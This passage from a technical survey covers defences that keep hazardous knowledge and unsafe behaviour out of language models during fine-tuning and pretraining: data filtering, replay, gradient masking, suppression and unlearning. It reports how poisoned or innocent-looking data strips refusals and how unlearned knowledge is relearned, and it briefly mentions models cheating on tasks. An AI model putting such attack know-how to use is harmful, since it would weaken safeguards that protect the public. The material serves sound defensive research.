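| ForgetFilter | 0.08 | 83.1 | 0.11 | 77.8 |

Safety fine-tuning left the model slightly less biased and less toxic than ForgetFilter did. The filter's advantage is that the model keeps what it learned about the task. In the bias experiment, it scored 83.1 on the task with ForgetFilter and 75.7 with safety fine-tuning. The filtered model also scored slightly higher than the model trained on all the data, perhaps because the unsafe examples had interfered with learning the task.

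Two simpler defences did less well. Adding safe examples to the mixed data barely reduced toxicity, from 0.45 to 0.43. Prompting the finished model to avoid stereotypes or toxic language reduced bias to 0.10 but toxicity only to 0.29.

Zhao and colleagues have no such result for harmful advice because they had no reliable way to score it automatically. That category is the closest to hazardous knowledge and the one where the filter made the most mistakes.

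### When the unsafe examples keep coming back

A model that is updated many times may be trained on the same bad material more than once. To simulate this, Zhao and colleagues alternated between 2,000 training steps on the mixed data and 2,000 steps on unbiased examples, using the same biased examples in every round.

The bias disappeared after each round of safety fine-tuning but returned as soon as the model was trained on the mixed data again. Over the rounds, the model became more biased than it had been after its first exposure. Safety fine-tuning had therefore only suppressed what the model had learned. Safe behaviour can also return quickly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that models relearn it faster than they first learned it.

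Prompting the model to correct itself also worked less well as the rounds went on. With ForgetFilter, bias stayed much lower in every round because the final model had trained on few of the biased examples. This is good evidence for filtering data before an update instead of repairing the model afterwards. It is weaker evidence for ForgetFilter as a long-term defence, because the experiment used the type of content on which the filter is most accurate and reused old examples in each round instead of adding new ones.

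### Where the forgetting signal fails

How much faster a model forgets unsafe examples than other examples depends on its size. Zhao and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with three versions of GPT-2. The smallest, with 334 million weights, forgot unsafe examples no faster than the rest, so the filter could not have told them apart. The gap was wider in larger models, and the researchers suspect that this is because larger models are better at distinguishing examples by meaning. The filter's failure in small models matters little for today's much larger ones, although the largest model tested had only 7 billion weights.

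A more serious problem is that the safe examples must concern the same kind of harm as the unsafe ones. When Zhao and colleagues used non-toxic text in step 3, the model's forgetting rate for toxic examples was about 60%. With unbiased answers instead, it was about 19%, slightly below the 20.6% for unrelated task data. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter would then discard the average useful example along with the average toxic one. A developer therefore must know in advance what kinds of harm the update might contain. The number of safe examples matters much less, since cutting it from 7,000 to 3,000 lowered F1 by about 1.2%.

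ForgetFilter also takes a lot of computation. The developer trains on most of the new data twice, with the safe training in between, and the model generates a continuation of every example before and after the safe training. This may be acceptable for a customer's few thousand examples, but it would be a heavy burden for a developer who releases a new version every few hours.

For hazardous knowledge, the main doubt is whether the model would forget it any faster than other data. Zhao and colleagues think that unsafe examples fade quickly because the safe ones contradict them. Safe data can contradict a biased answer by giving "unknown" as the answer to the same question, but it usually contains nothing that contradicts a dangerous fact. Suppose an update mentions that the harbour clock in Velm runs eleven minutes fast. Articles about tides and railway timetables don't contradict this, so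 a model trained on them would probably forget it no faster than anything else it had just learned. To contradict it, the developer would have to write that the clock is right. Doing the same for hazardous knowledge would require knowing every dangerous fact in advance and writing a falsehood for each.

Refusals might be a more practical choice of safe data. If step 3 trained the model to decline questions about clocks in Velm, the model would soon stop reproducing the answers, and the filter could pick those examples out. But the model might also start to decline harmless questions about the town, and the filter would then remove those examples too. Updates also often consist of articles, such as virology papers, instead of questions and answers, and a refusal doesn't fit naturally in the middle of an article.

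Counting shared words is a poor way to detect the loss of a single fact. If the model has learned a twenty-word sentence perfectly, and the safe training changes only "eleven" to "nine", the overlap falls from 1.00 to 0.95. The model has forgotten the fact, but the forgetting rate is only 0.05, so the filter keeps the sentence.

One experiment in the paper's appendix also fits badly with the idea that contradiction drives the forgetting. Zhao and colleagues replaced the safe text in step 3 with toxic text, and the model still forgot the earlier toxic examples faster than anything else. Toxic text hardly contradicts other toxic text, so something else must contribute, perhaps how closely the new text resembles the old. They leave the question open. They suggest that selective forgetting could one day remove knowledge about making biochemical weapons, but they did not test this.

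### Protecting refusals with replay, regularisation and merging

Instead of filtering the data, a developer can train on all of it and try to preserve the model's good behaviour. Continual learning researchers have long worked on a similar problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated refusing harmful requests as the old skill. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film reviews or programming while testing three kinds of protection.

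In replay, the model revisits stored examples of the old skill during the new training. The most successful version, Dark Experience Replay, stores harmful prompts together with the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token. It then minimises

task loss + *λ* ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

where *f*(*x*) is the current model's scores for a stored prompt, *z* is the safe model's scores, and *λ* sets how much weight the old behaviour gets.

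Regularisation limits how far the model can move from its earlier state, without replaying stored examples. Elastic Weight Consolidation adds a penalty of

Σ (*λ*/2) *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)²

where *θ*ᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* in the safe model and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the safe behaviour depends on it. Important weights therefore become costly to change. A gentler method, Learning without Forgetting, lets the weights move but keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to that of the safe model.

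Merging happens after training. Alssum and colleagues used MagMax, which compares how far each weight moved during the safety training and during the task training, and keeps the larger change.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered after training on mathematics, averaged over three test sets. In the poisoned data, a tenth of the examples were harmful.

| Method | Harmful requests answered, clean data | Harmful requests answered, poisoned data | Mathematics score, clean data |
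| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 44.8% | not tested | 23.8% |
| MagMax merging | 16.0% | not tested | 22.8% |

Without protection, training on school mathematics alone made the model answer two thirds of harmful requests, compared with 6.2% after training on film reviews. Elastic Weight Consolidation protected refusals poorly after mathematics training, and in the programming experiment it cut the task score from 20.7% to 8.5%.

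Learning without Forgetting seemed to work as well as replay until the data contained more harmful examples. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the model answered 55.6% of harmful requests, while with Dark Experience Replay it answered only 4.8% even at a rate of 30%. Replay also needs little storage. Reducing the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the share of harmful requests answered after training on the standard poisoned data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But replay made the model refuse more harmless prompts that looked dangerous. After training on the poisoned data, it refused 14.4% of them, compared with 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting and 1.3% without protection.

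These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found replay almost useless against toxicity, but the experiments were quite different. Zhao and colleagues used data that was half unsafe and added safe examples to it, whereas Dark Experience Replay trains the model to copy its own earlier outputs.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) studied two ways to use the stored examples: training on written refusals and copying the original model's scores. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German news summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Without protection, both models answered more harmful requests after every sequence than before it. The average rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

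Training Mistral on written refusals cut the share of harmful requests it answered to 1.0%, but raised the share of harmless prompts it refused from 13.0% to 66.4%. When it was trained to copy the original model's scores instead, it refused 18.1% of the harmless prompts and answered 46.7% of the harmful requests. Copying preserves the original model's behavior, and the original Mistral answered about half of harmful requests, so copying suits only models that already behave well.

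The order of the updates mattered too. Science questions raised Llama's rate to 10.4% when they came first, but the sequences that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. A developer who tests each update separately on the original model could miss this effect.

Longer sequences of fine-tuning tasks can do more damage to a model's safety. *LiT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on eight tasks in a row with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. This raised the share of unsafe answers on one test from 8.65% to 51.73%.

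Forgetting rates may help developers choose which examples to replay. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) tracks which safety examples a model forgets during harmful fine-tuning, and finds that some are vulnerable to being forgotten however much harmful data is used. A developer with room to store only 50 examples could start with these.

Alssum and colleagues tested replay, regularisation and merging only as ways to preserve refusals. As with refusal training, a model protected this way can still learn something dangerous from the update.

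### Choosing examples by their effect on the model

A content filter would not flag the school mathematics that undid the refusals in *Unforgotten Safety*. Attackers can also rewrite harmful examples until they pass a moderation filter, as in an attack that *Antibody* (2026) cites. Since 2025, several teams have therefore returned to ForgetFilter's idea of judging an example by its effect on the model, usually without training the model on all the data first.

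*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar method. It gives each example a weight and adjusts that weight during training, so a suspicious example counts for less instead of being removed. The adjustment depends on the gap between the example's loss under a model learning both the new data and a set of safe examples, and its loss under a model learning only the new data. A large gap suggests that the example conflicts with the safe ones, so the method lowers its weight.

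In practice, Hu and colleagues assume that the second loss is close to zero. A harmless example can then lose weight just because it is difficult. Like ForgetFilter, their method needs safe examples. But one version trains a small network to predict the weights, so it can score new data without starting again, which would be useful for a model that is updated often.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) select training data without needing any safe examples. From each batch, they discard examples with an unusually high or low loss, calculate the size of each remaining example's gradient, and train on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. They fine-tuned three models on four tasks in sequence. Averaged over the stages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 10.2% of harmful requests with this selection and 36.7%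 with ordinary training. Random selection gave 31.1%, so training on less data explains only a small part of the improvement. The method needs 51% more computing power.

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, unlike the long answers a chatbot usually writes. The method therefore seems to detect mismatched style more than dangerous content. It is also poorly suited to updates meant to teach new facts, because a fact to which the model assigns low probability tends to produce a large gradient whether it is about a weapon or a football result.

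Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, look at the direction of the change instead of its size. They train one copy of the model on safe responses and another on harmful ones. The difference between each copy's weights and the original's gives a safety direction and a danger direction. For every new example, they calculate the change that a single training step would make to the weights and score it as

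(movement in the danger direction) − (movement in the safety direction)

They scale the changes to equal length first, since examples with short responses would otherwise tend to get higher scores.

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues ranked ordinary instruction data by risk, took five groups of 1,000 examples from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. Qwen3-8B answered 71.3% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest group and 2.6% after training on the safest, although none of the data was openly harmful. The rate fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 comparisons, while no earlier scoring method produced a steady fall in more than one of six. Scores from the 8-billion-weight model also worked for a version four times as large, which would reduce the computation the method needs. Wang and colleagues point out that the same ranking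 could help an attacker choose the innocent-looking data that does the most damage.

Filtering with a good ranking can still leave a model unsafe. *DataShield* (2026) describes experiments that removed the riskiest 20% of two ordinary instruction datasets before fine-tuning. This usually helped, but in one case Llama 3 still answered 60% of harmful requests, up from 12.75% before fine-tuning. The damage may be spread over so many examples that removing a fifth of the data is not enough.

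Openly harmful examples are easier to find, at least once a fine-tuned model has given a harmful answer. The method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses gradients to trace such an answer back to the training data. It picked out 250 harmful examples among 5,000 with nearly 100% precision. A developer could use it to clean the data and repeat an update, but only after noticing the harmful answer.

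These newer methods were built to protect safe behaviour, and it is uncertain how well they would screen for dangerous facts. Wang and colleagues' approach looks the easiest to adapt. A developer could train a copy of the model on a forget set about weapons biology, use the resulting change in the weights as the danger direction, and score each new document against it. But ordinary virology papers would probably change the weights in much the same direction, so the filter could discard the adjacent knowledge that the update was supposed to add.

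## Suppressing or isolating hazardous knowledge during training

Because some hazardous documents usually get past a data filter, researchers have developed two methods that work during training. Isolation lets the model learn the hazardous material but confines it to a small group of weights, which the developer later deletes. Suppression interrupts ordinary training at intervals to push the model away from the material. Researchers have tested both mainly in pretraining, on small models, using topics such as medicine in place of hazardous ones.

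### Gradient routing

Isolation of this kind comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask, a set of numbers that depends on what the example is about. In the simplest version, weight *i* changes by

−*η* *m*ᵢ(*x*) *g*ᵢ(*x*)

where *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the gradient for example *x*, *η* is the step size, and *m*ᵢ(*x*) is the mask. A mask value of 1 leaves the change as it is, and 0 blocks it. The model still uses all its weights to read the text and predict the next token. The mask restricts only what it learns.

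Cloud and colleagues add spare units to the model, route the forget set's gradients to those units during training, and delete the units afterwards to remove the knowledge. A short round of training on ordinary text then repairs the damage caused by the deletion. They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, but the model also got worse at the other stories. When they labelled every story, filtering was the most robust to retraining.

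Cloud and colleagues' largest test targeted virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 words, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology documents and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the deletion damaged the model generally. After 32 repair steps on web text and some retraining on two of the biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The biology figure barely changed when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the routing had affected more than those words. But retraining on two documents is a very weak attack, and Cloud and colleagues say the results depend heavily on which data and units the developer chooses.

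### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version called selective gradient masking. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and hidden units, which process each position separately. In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer as removable, or about 2% of the layer's weights. Each training example's label determines how training on it can affect these weights and the rest.

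| Label | Weights used to make predictions | Weights the example can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous | All | Removable weights only |
| Uncertain or missing | All | All |
| Harmless | All except the removable weights | All except the removable weights |

Training the model on harmless text with the removable weights switched off teaches it to work without them. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which should delete the hazardous knowledge and leave most of the model's other knowledge intact.

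The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients as they passed back through the network. This distorted the changes to other weights, and hazardous text could still alter some of the weights the developer meant to keep. Selective gradient masking computes the full gradient first, then discards the part that would change the weights the developer wants to keep.

### Why unlabelled text collects in the same weights

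The main advantage of isolation is that knowledge from unlabelled hazardous text also tends to end up in the removable weights, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If isolation worked only on labelled text, a developer could more simply use the same labels to filter the data.

Suppose a developer labels the Velm town guide as hazardous but misses the ferry timetable. Training on the guide changes only the removable weights, so they come to store the model's information about Velm. When the model later trains on the timetable, it uses all its weights, and the removable ones already help predict the text. The remaining errors are smaller, so training changes the other weights less. Any new information in the timetable mostly changes the removable weights, which already store information about Velm.

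Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They gave the trained model new stories without any masks and measured how strongly each would change the weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish stories would have changed the removable weights much more than the other weights. The evidence from the other weights was less clear, because English stories would have changed them only slightly more than Spanish ones.

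They also measured how much knowledge leaked into the weights that remained after deletion. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked. If a filter had missed the same text, leakage would have been 100%, because the model would have trained on it normally. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

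Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English. A paper on weapons biology uses much of the same vocabulary as one on vaccines, so the gradients from the two are less likely to separate cleanly.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried more realistic subjects, adding a small removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained models with 800 million weights and labelled only half of the data. With the modules for the unwanted subjects switched off, the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. For a filtered model, the figure was 85%. Much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is how to write English, which helps explain why even the lower figure is as high as 60%.

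### What isolation costs, and how well it lasts

Shilov and colleagues' main experiment tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They compared masking to two filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the effective loss of training on each subject, where 99% means that an ordinary model would match the result with 1% of the computation.

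| Subject | Selective gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more articles about other subjects. Masking removed the most biology but lost about 5% of the training on general knowledge. It also did far more damage to adjacent knowledge than the weak filter, which removed nearly all the biology by this measure. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking is still the better trade-off because, at any given level of other knowledge, it left the model worse at biology than either filter did. A developer who cares more about keeping medical knowledge than about removing the last few points of biology might choose the weak filter.

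To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million tokens of biology, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. Biology made up 3.7% of the original 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Masking therefore came close to erasing the model's knowledge of biology, since relearning it took roughly two thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had seen.

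Some of the removal was shallower, however. Masking had left the model slightly worse at everything, which could slow its relearning, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match the masked model's general knowledge. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, and the two were level by the end.

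Isolation also leaves the developer with a model from before the deletion, which vetted researchers could use, and one from after it, which the public could use. In the standard setting, though, the model learned biology so inefficiently that even before deletion it was no better at the subject than an ordinary model given 15% of the training. Looser masks raised this figure to 70%, but they also raised the figure after deletion from 1% to 12%.

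Roland and colleagues designed their modules for this purpose. A single training run can serve customers with different combinations of subjects, whereas filtering would require a separate model for each combination. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the results stayed close to those of filtering. The researchers tested relearning with only about half a million tokens per subject. The complete model needs strict protection, because anyone who obtains it can switch a module back on and fully restore the ability.

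### DETER

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the data and then uses some of the discarded documents to train the model in the wrong direction. It does not set any weights aside.

They target medicine, as Rathi and Radford did in their experiments with token filtering. A classifier ranks documents from a collection of educational web pages by medical content, and the filter removes the top 20% of tokens. This catches 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removes is not medical. For suppression, they use only the top 5%, which has a much higher share of medical text.

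Training on the filtered text then proceeds normally, except that every 50 steps the model takes one step that raises the loss on a batch of the removed documents. Leaving out the optimizer, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇*ℓ*(*θ*; *B*)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη* ∇*ℓ*(*θ*; *B*ꜰ)

where *θ* is the weights, *ℓ* is the loss, *B* is a batch of filtered text and *B*ꜰ is a batch of removed medical text. The constant *c* makes the suppression step larger. It was 5 in most of the main runs and 3 for the largest model. If the removed documents included the Velm town guide, a suppression step would make "eleven" less likely after "the harbour clock in Velm runs", and the next 50 ordinary steps would repair most of the harm to sentences about other clocks.

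DETER keeps separate running averages of recent gradients for the steps that suppress medical knowledge and for the ordinary training steps. The optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights, uses these averages to smooth and scale each step. If both kinds of step shared them, some of the effect of each would carry over into the other.

In one experiment on a model with 224 million weights, shared averages raised the loss on biology papers by 54.1, compared with 2.0 for separate ones. Shared averages also raised the loss on medicine, the subject being suppressed, by 25.2 instead of 8.1, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Separate averages increase training memory by between a third and a half, while the suppression steps add only about 2% to the computation.

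### How much harder DETER makes relearning

To test the models, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned them on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. They counted how many million tokens each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They applied RMU to the filtered model using as much medical text as DETER used.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
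| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The suppression has to happen during pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi instead raised the loss on the same documents after pretraining the 521M model, the model needed only about 1.06 times as much fine-tuning to learn the hazardous knowledge as it did with filtering alone.

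DETER did moderate damage to knowledge of biology. In the largest model, it raised the loss on the correct answers to biology exam questions by 0.59 compared with no filtering. Filtering alone raised it by 0.44, token filtering by 1.01 and RMU by 1.13. On medical questions, the loss rose by 4.09 with DETER and 1.27 with filtering alone. In the smallest model, DETER raised the biology loss by 1.01, but the largest model's gentler setting of *c* may explain part of the difference.

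Starting the suppression later made medicine harder to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi began it after 60% of pretraining and applied it every 20 training steps, to keep the total number of suppression steps the same. The 521M model then needed 16 times as much fine-tuning to relearn medicine as with filtering alone, up from 13.5 times with the earlier start. But the loss on biology questions rose by 1.02 instead of 0.70. In the smallest model, suppressing every 20 steps from the beginning gave no such benefit, so the timing seems to matter. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model must learn to tell medicine from other subjects before training can suppress medicine alone, and that larger models learn this sooner.

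In absolute terms, the protection is weak. The attack needs two million tokens, which is about 50 fine-tuning steps and equals 0.01% of the pretraining text. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, it would take one high-end chip about a minute. The protection grows with model size when measured in tokens, but not when measured as a share of pretraining text. The attack needed 0.017% for the 113M model and 0.010% for the largest.

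DETER's high losses before fine-tuning also don't show that the model lacks the knowledge. In the 521M model, the loss on PubMed papers rose by 11.1. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens would give a total loss of only 10.8, so the model must have learned to avoid the correct tokens. Shilov and colleagues adjusted their models' outputs before measuring the loss to avoid counting this effect as forgetting.

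DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions did not last. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens, the DETER model was still worse at these questions than the model with document filtering alone, but no worse than the token-filtered model.

Medicine is also an easier test than real hazardous knowledge, because it is a large subject with plenty of text to suppress, while weapons biology is small and overlaps heavily with ordinary virology. Labelling mistakes also do more harm under suppression than under filtering. If a useful paper is mislabelled, a filter only leaves it out of training, but DETER may train the model against it.

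### Why filtering looks weak here and strong in *Deep Ignorance*

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the effect of filtering disappeared after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, or two to three steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lagged behind their unfiltered model after about 3,000 times as many tokens.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on the text of medical papers, which depends partly on knowing how such papers are written. Filtering had raised this loss by only 0.21 in the largest model. The unfiltered model, which set the target, had trained on web pages and was not fine-tuned on PubMed. A filtered model could therefore match it by adapting to the style of medical papers, without learning much medicine.

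Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. When the filtered 521M model reached the target, it had caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed text but had become slightly worse at medical questions. Its loss on those questions was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 before the fine-tuning.

The Wikipedia experiment supports the same conclusion. Shilov and colleagues also measured loss, but their filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens to catch up. Both the pretraining text and the biology articles came from Wikipedia, so the models had no new style to learn and could improve only by learning biology.

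The two attacks also differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that restored each model fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues used one fixed rate. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also nearly seven times as large and were trained on far more text. These differences don't show that filtering is weak at keeping dangerous facts out of a model, but they make DETER's twentyfold advantage hard to interpret, because part of it may be the time needed to undo an aversion to medical words. Some of the advantage seems real. When the 521M DETER model reached the PubMed target, its loss on medical questions was 2.32 above the unfiltered model's. The gap for the token-filtered model was almost the same, 2.34, after about a ninth as much fine-tuning.

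### Using these methods in a later update

Isolation can work after pretraining. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of invented people. The people were divided into six groups, and each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. General test scores barely moved. A simple unlearning method restricted to the right weights then removed the details thoroughly, and attempts to bring them back mostly failed. The leading methods, which had to find the weights themselves, were much less precise.

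But the details were entirely new to the models, and every one had a label. Hazardous knowledge may already be in a model before the update. If the model learned about Velm's clock in pretraining, a new article about the clock will change the removable weights very little, because the model already predicts the article well. Deleting those weights will remove almost none of the model's knowledge of the clock.

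Absorption also depends on when the removable weights enter training. Roland and colleagues tested adapters, small sets of added weights, by training them on each subject after the main model was finished. The adapters worked about as well as the built-in modules when the labels were complete, but did no better than filtering, at 85%, when half the labels were missing. This was because the main model had learned from the unlabelled virology before the adapters existed. In an update, the removable weights should therefore be active from the first step and learn from unlabelled text too.

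*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a similar design for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The method adds two adapters to an existing model such as Qwen3-8B, one of them meant for removal. Ordinary examples can train both adapters. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour in an example, that example trains only the removable adapter, at double strength to keep the overall strength of training the same. The method targets behaviours such as cheating on a task, and it is unclear how well it would isolate facts.

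The evidence for using DETER in updates is weaker. Even when suppression started at 60% of pretraining, the 521M model still had about four billion tokens of ordinary training between suppression steps to recover, and many updates are much smaller. The model had also trained on filtered text from the start, so it had little medical knowledge to hide. In the smallest model, suppression gave some protection even without filtering, but it reduced general ability more. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model trained on unfiltered text could keep the medical knowledge despite the suppression. To try DETER in an update, a developer would need to filter the new data, keep a stock of hazardous documents to train against, and mix in enough ordinary text to repair the damage from suppression.

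Both methods also require control of the training program. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could build in the masks or suppression steps, but someone who downloads the weights can train without them.

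## Editing the weights after an update

Unlearning in the narrow sense starts from a finished model. The developer needs its weights, a forget set and usually a retain set, but doesn't need to have trained it. Most methods fine-tune the model to minimise

forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model gets worse, or just changes, on the retain set, and *α* sets the weight of this loss. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss. Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and RMU date from 2024 or earlier, and current work still builds on them.

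### Gradient ascent

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which raises the loss −ln *p* on each text in the forget set. Ordinary training lowers this loss, so raising it is meant to reverse the steps that taught the model those texts. DETER's suppression steps also use gradient ascent, with 50 ordinary training steps in between to repair the damage.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss has no upper limit. In the Velm example, the developer wants to stop when the probability of "eleven" is back to about 0.001 (a loss of 6.9), its level before the model trained on the town guide, but gradient ascent continues to 0.000001 (a loss of 13.8) and beyond. Ordinary training slows down as *p*, the probability of the right token, approaches 1, because each example pushes on the model's raw score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*. Gradient ascent moves *p* toward 0,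 so the push grows to full strength and stays there. Every further step also disturbs the weights that the model uses for other clocks and numbers.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a test in which a model first learns about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. They measured success by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the edited model and one never trained on the authors to be forgotten. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

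When the model had to forget two of the authors, gradient ascent scored best after six steps and then deteriorated sharply. The model's general ability also collapsed, and it began to produce gibberish. A developer can try to stop before this happens, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best time to stop. Adding a retain loss, a combination called gradient difference, usually helps, but it didn't prevent the collapse.

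### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues wanted a push that fades once it has done its work. They adapted a method that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and treated the forget set as a list of rejected answers with no preferred ones. The forget loss for a text is

(2/*β*) ln(1 + *r*^*β*), where *r* = *p*/*p*₀

Here *p* is the probability that the current model gives to the text, *p*₀ is the original model's probability, and *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero, whereas gradient ascent's forget loss, ln *p*, can fall forever. Its gradient is the same as gradient ascent's, multiplied by

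*w* = 2*r*^*β* / (1 + *r*^*β*)

At the start *r* is 1, so *w* is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With *β* = 1, *w* falls to 0.18 when the probability of "eleven" has dropped from 0.95 to 0.095, and to 0.002 when the probability has dropped to 0.00095. A smaller *β* makes *w* fall more slowly. With *β* = 0.1, *w* is still 0.67 at a probability of 0.00095, and as *β* approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

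For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while negative preference optimization moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Negative preference optimization therefore delays collapse a great deal but doesn't rule it out. On TOFU, it was the only method to pass when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, and with a retain loss added, it kept most of the model's general ability. The edited model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors.

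The shrinking updates can also leave some hazardous knowledge in the model. The factor *w* depends only on the probability the model assigns to the texts in the forget set, so training nearly stops once that probability is low, regardless of what the weights still contain.

### RMU

Li and colleagues aimed RMU at the model's internal activity instead of its outputs. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, picks one layer and trains the model with these two losses:

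forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c u*‖²

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

The vector for token *t* is *h*(*t*) in the edited model and *h*₀(*t*) in the original. The direction *u* is chosen at random once, at the start, and *c* sets how far along it the vectors should go. The first loss pulls every vector from hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, while the second keeps each vector from the retain set close to its original value. Li and colleagues found that unusually large vectors in an early layer are hard for later layers to process. They changed only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

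RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An earlier method that relies partly on gradient ascent lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, but it reduced the MMLU score to 44.7% and fluency from 7.33 to 1.00 on a ten-point scale.

RMU's characteristic fault comes from pushing all the vectors for a topic toward one point. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) explain in *Forget What Comes Next* that if all the vectors reached that point, the later layers would receive the same input for every question on the topic, and the model would have to answer them all the same way. In practice the answers are often nonsense, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) attributes this to nearly random scores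 for the next token. RMU can also remove related facts. When Shkabrii and colleagues used it to remove the occupations of some invented people, the model's accuracy on the same people's university subjects fell from 99% to 19%.

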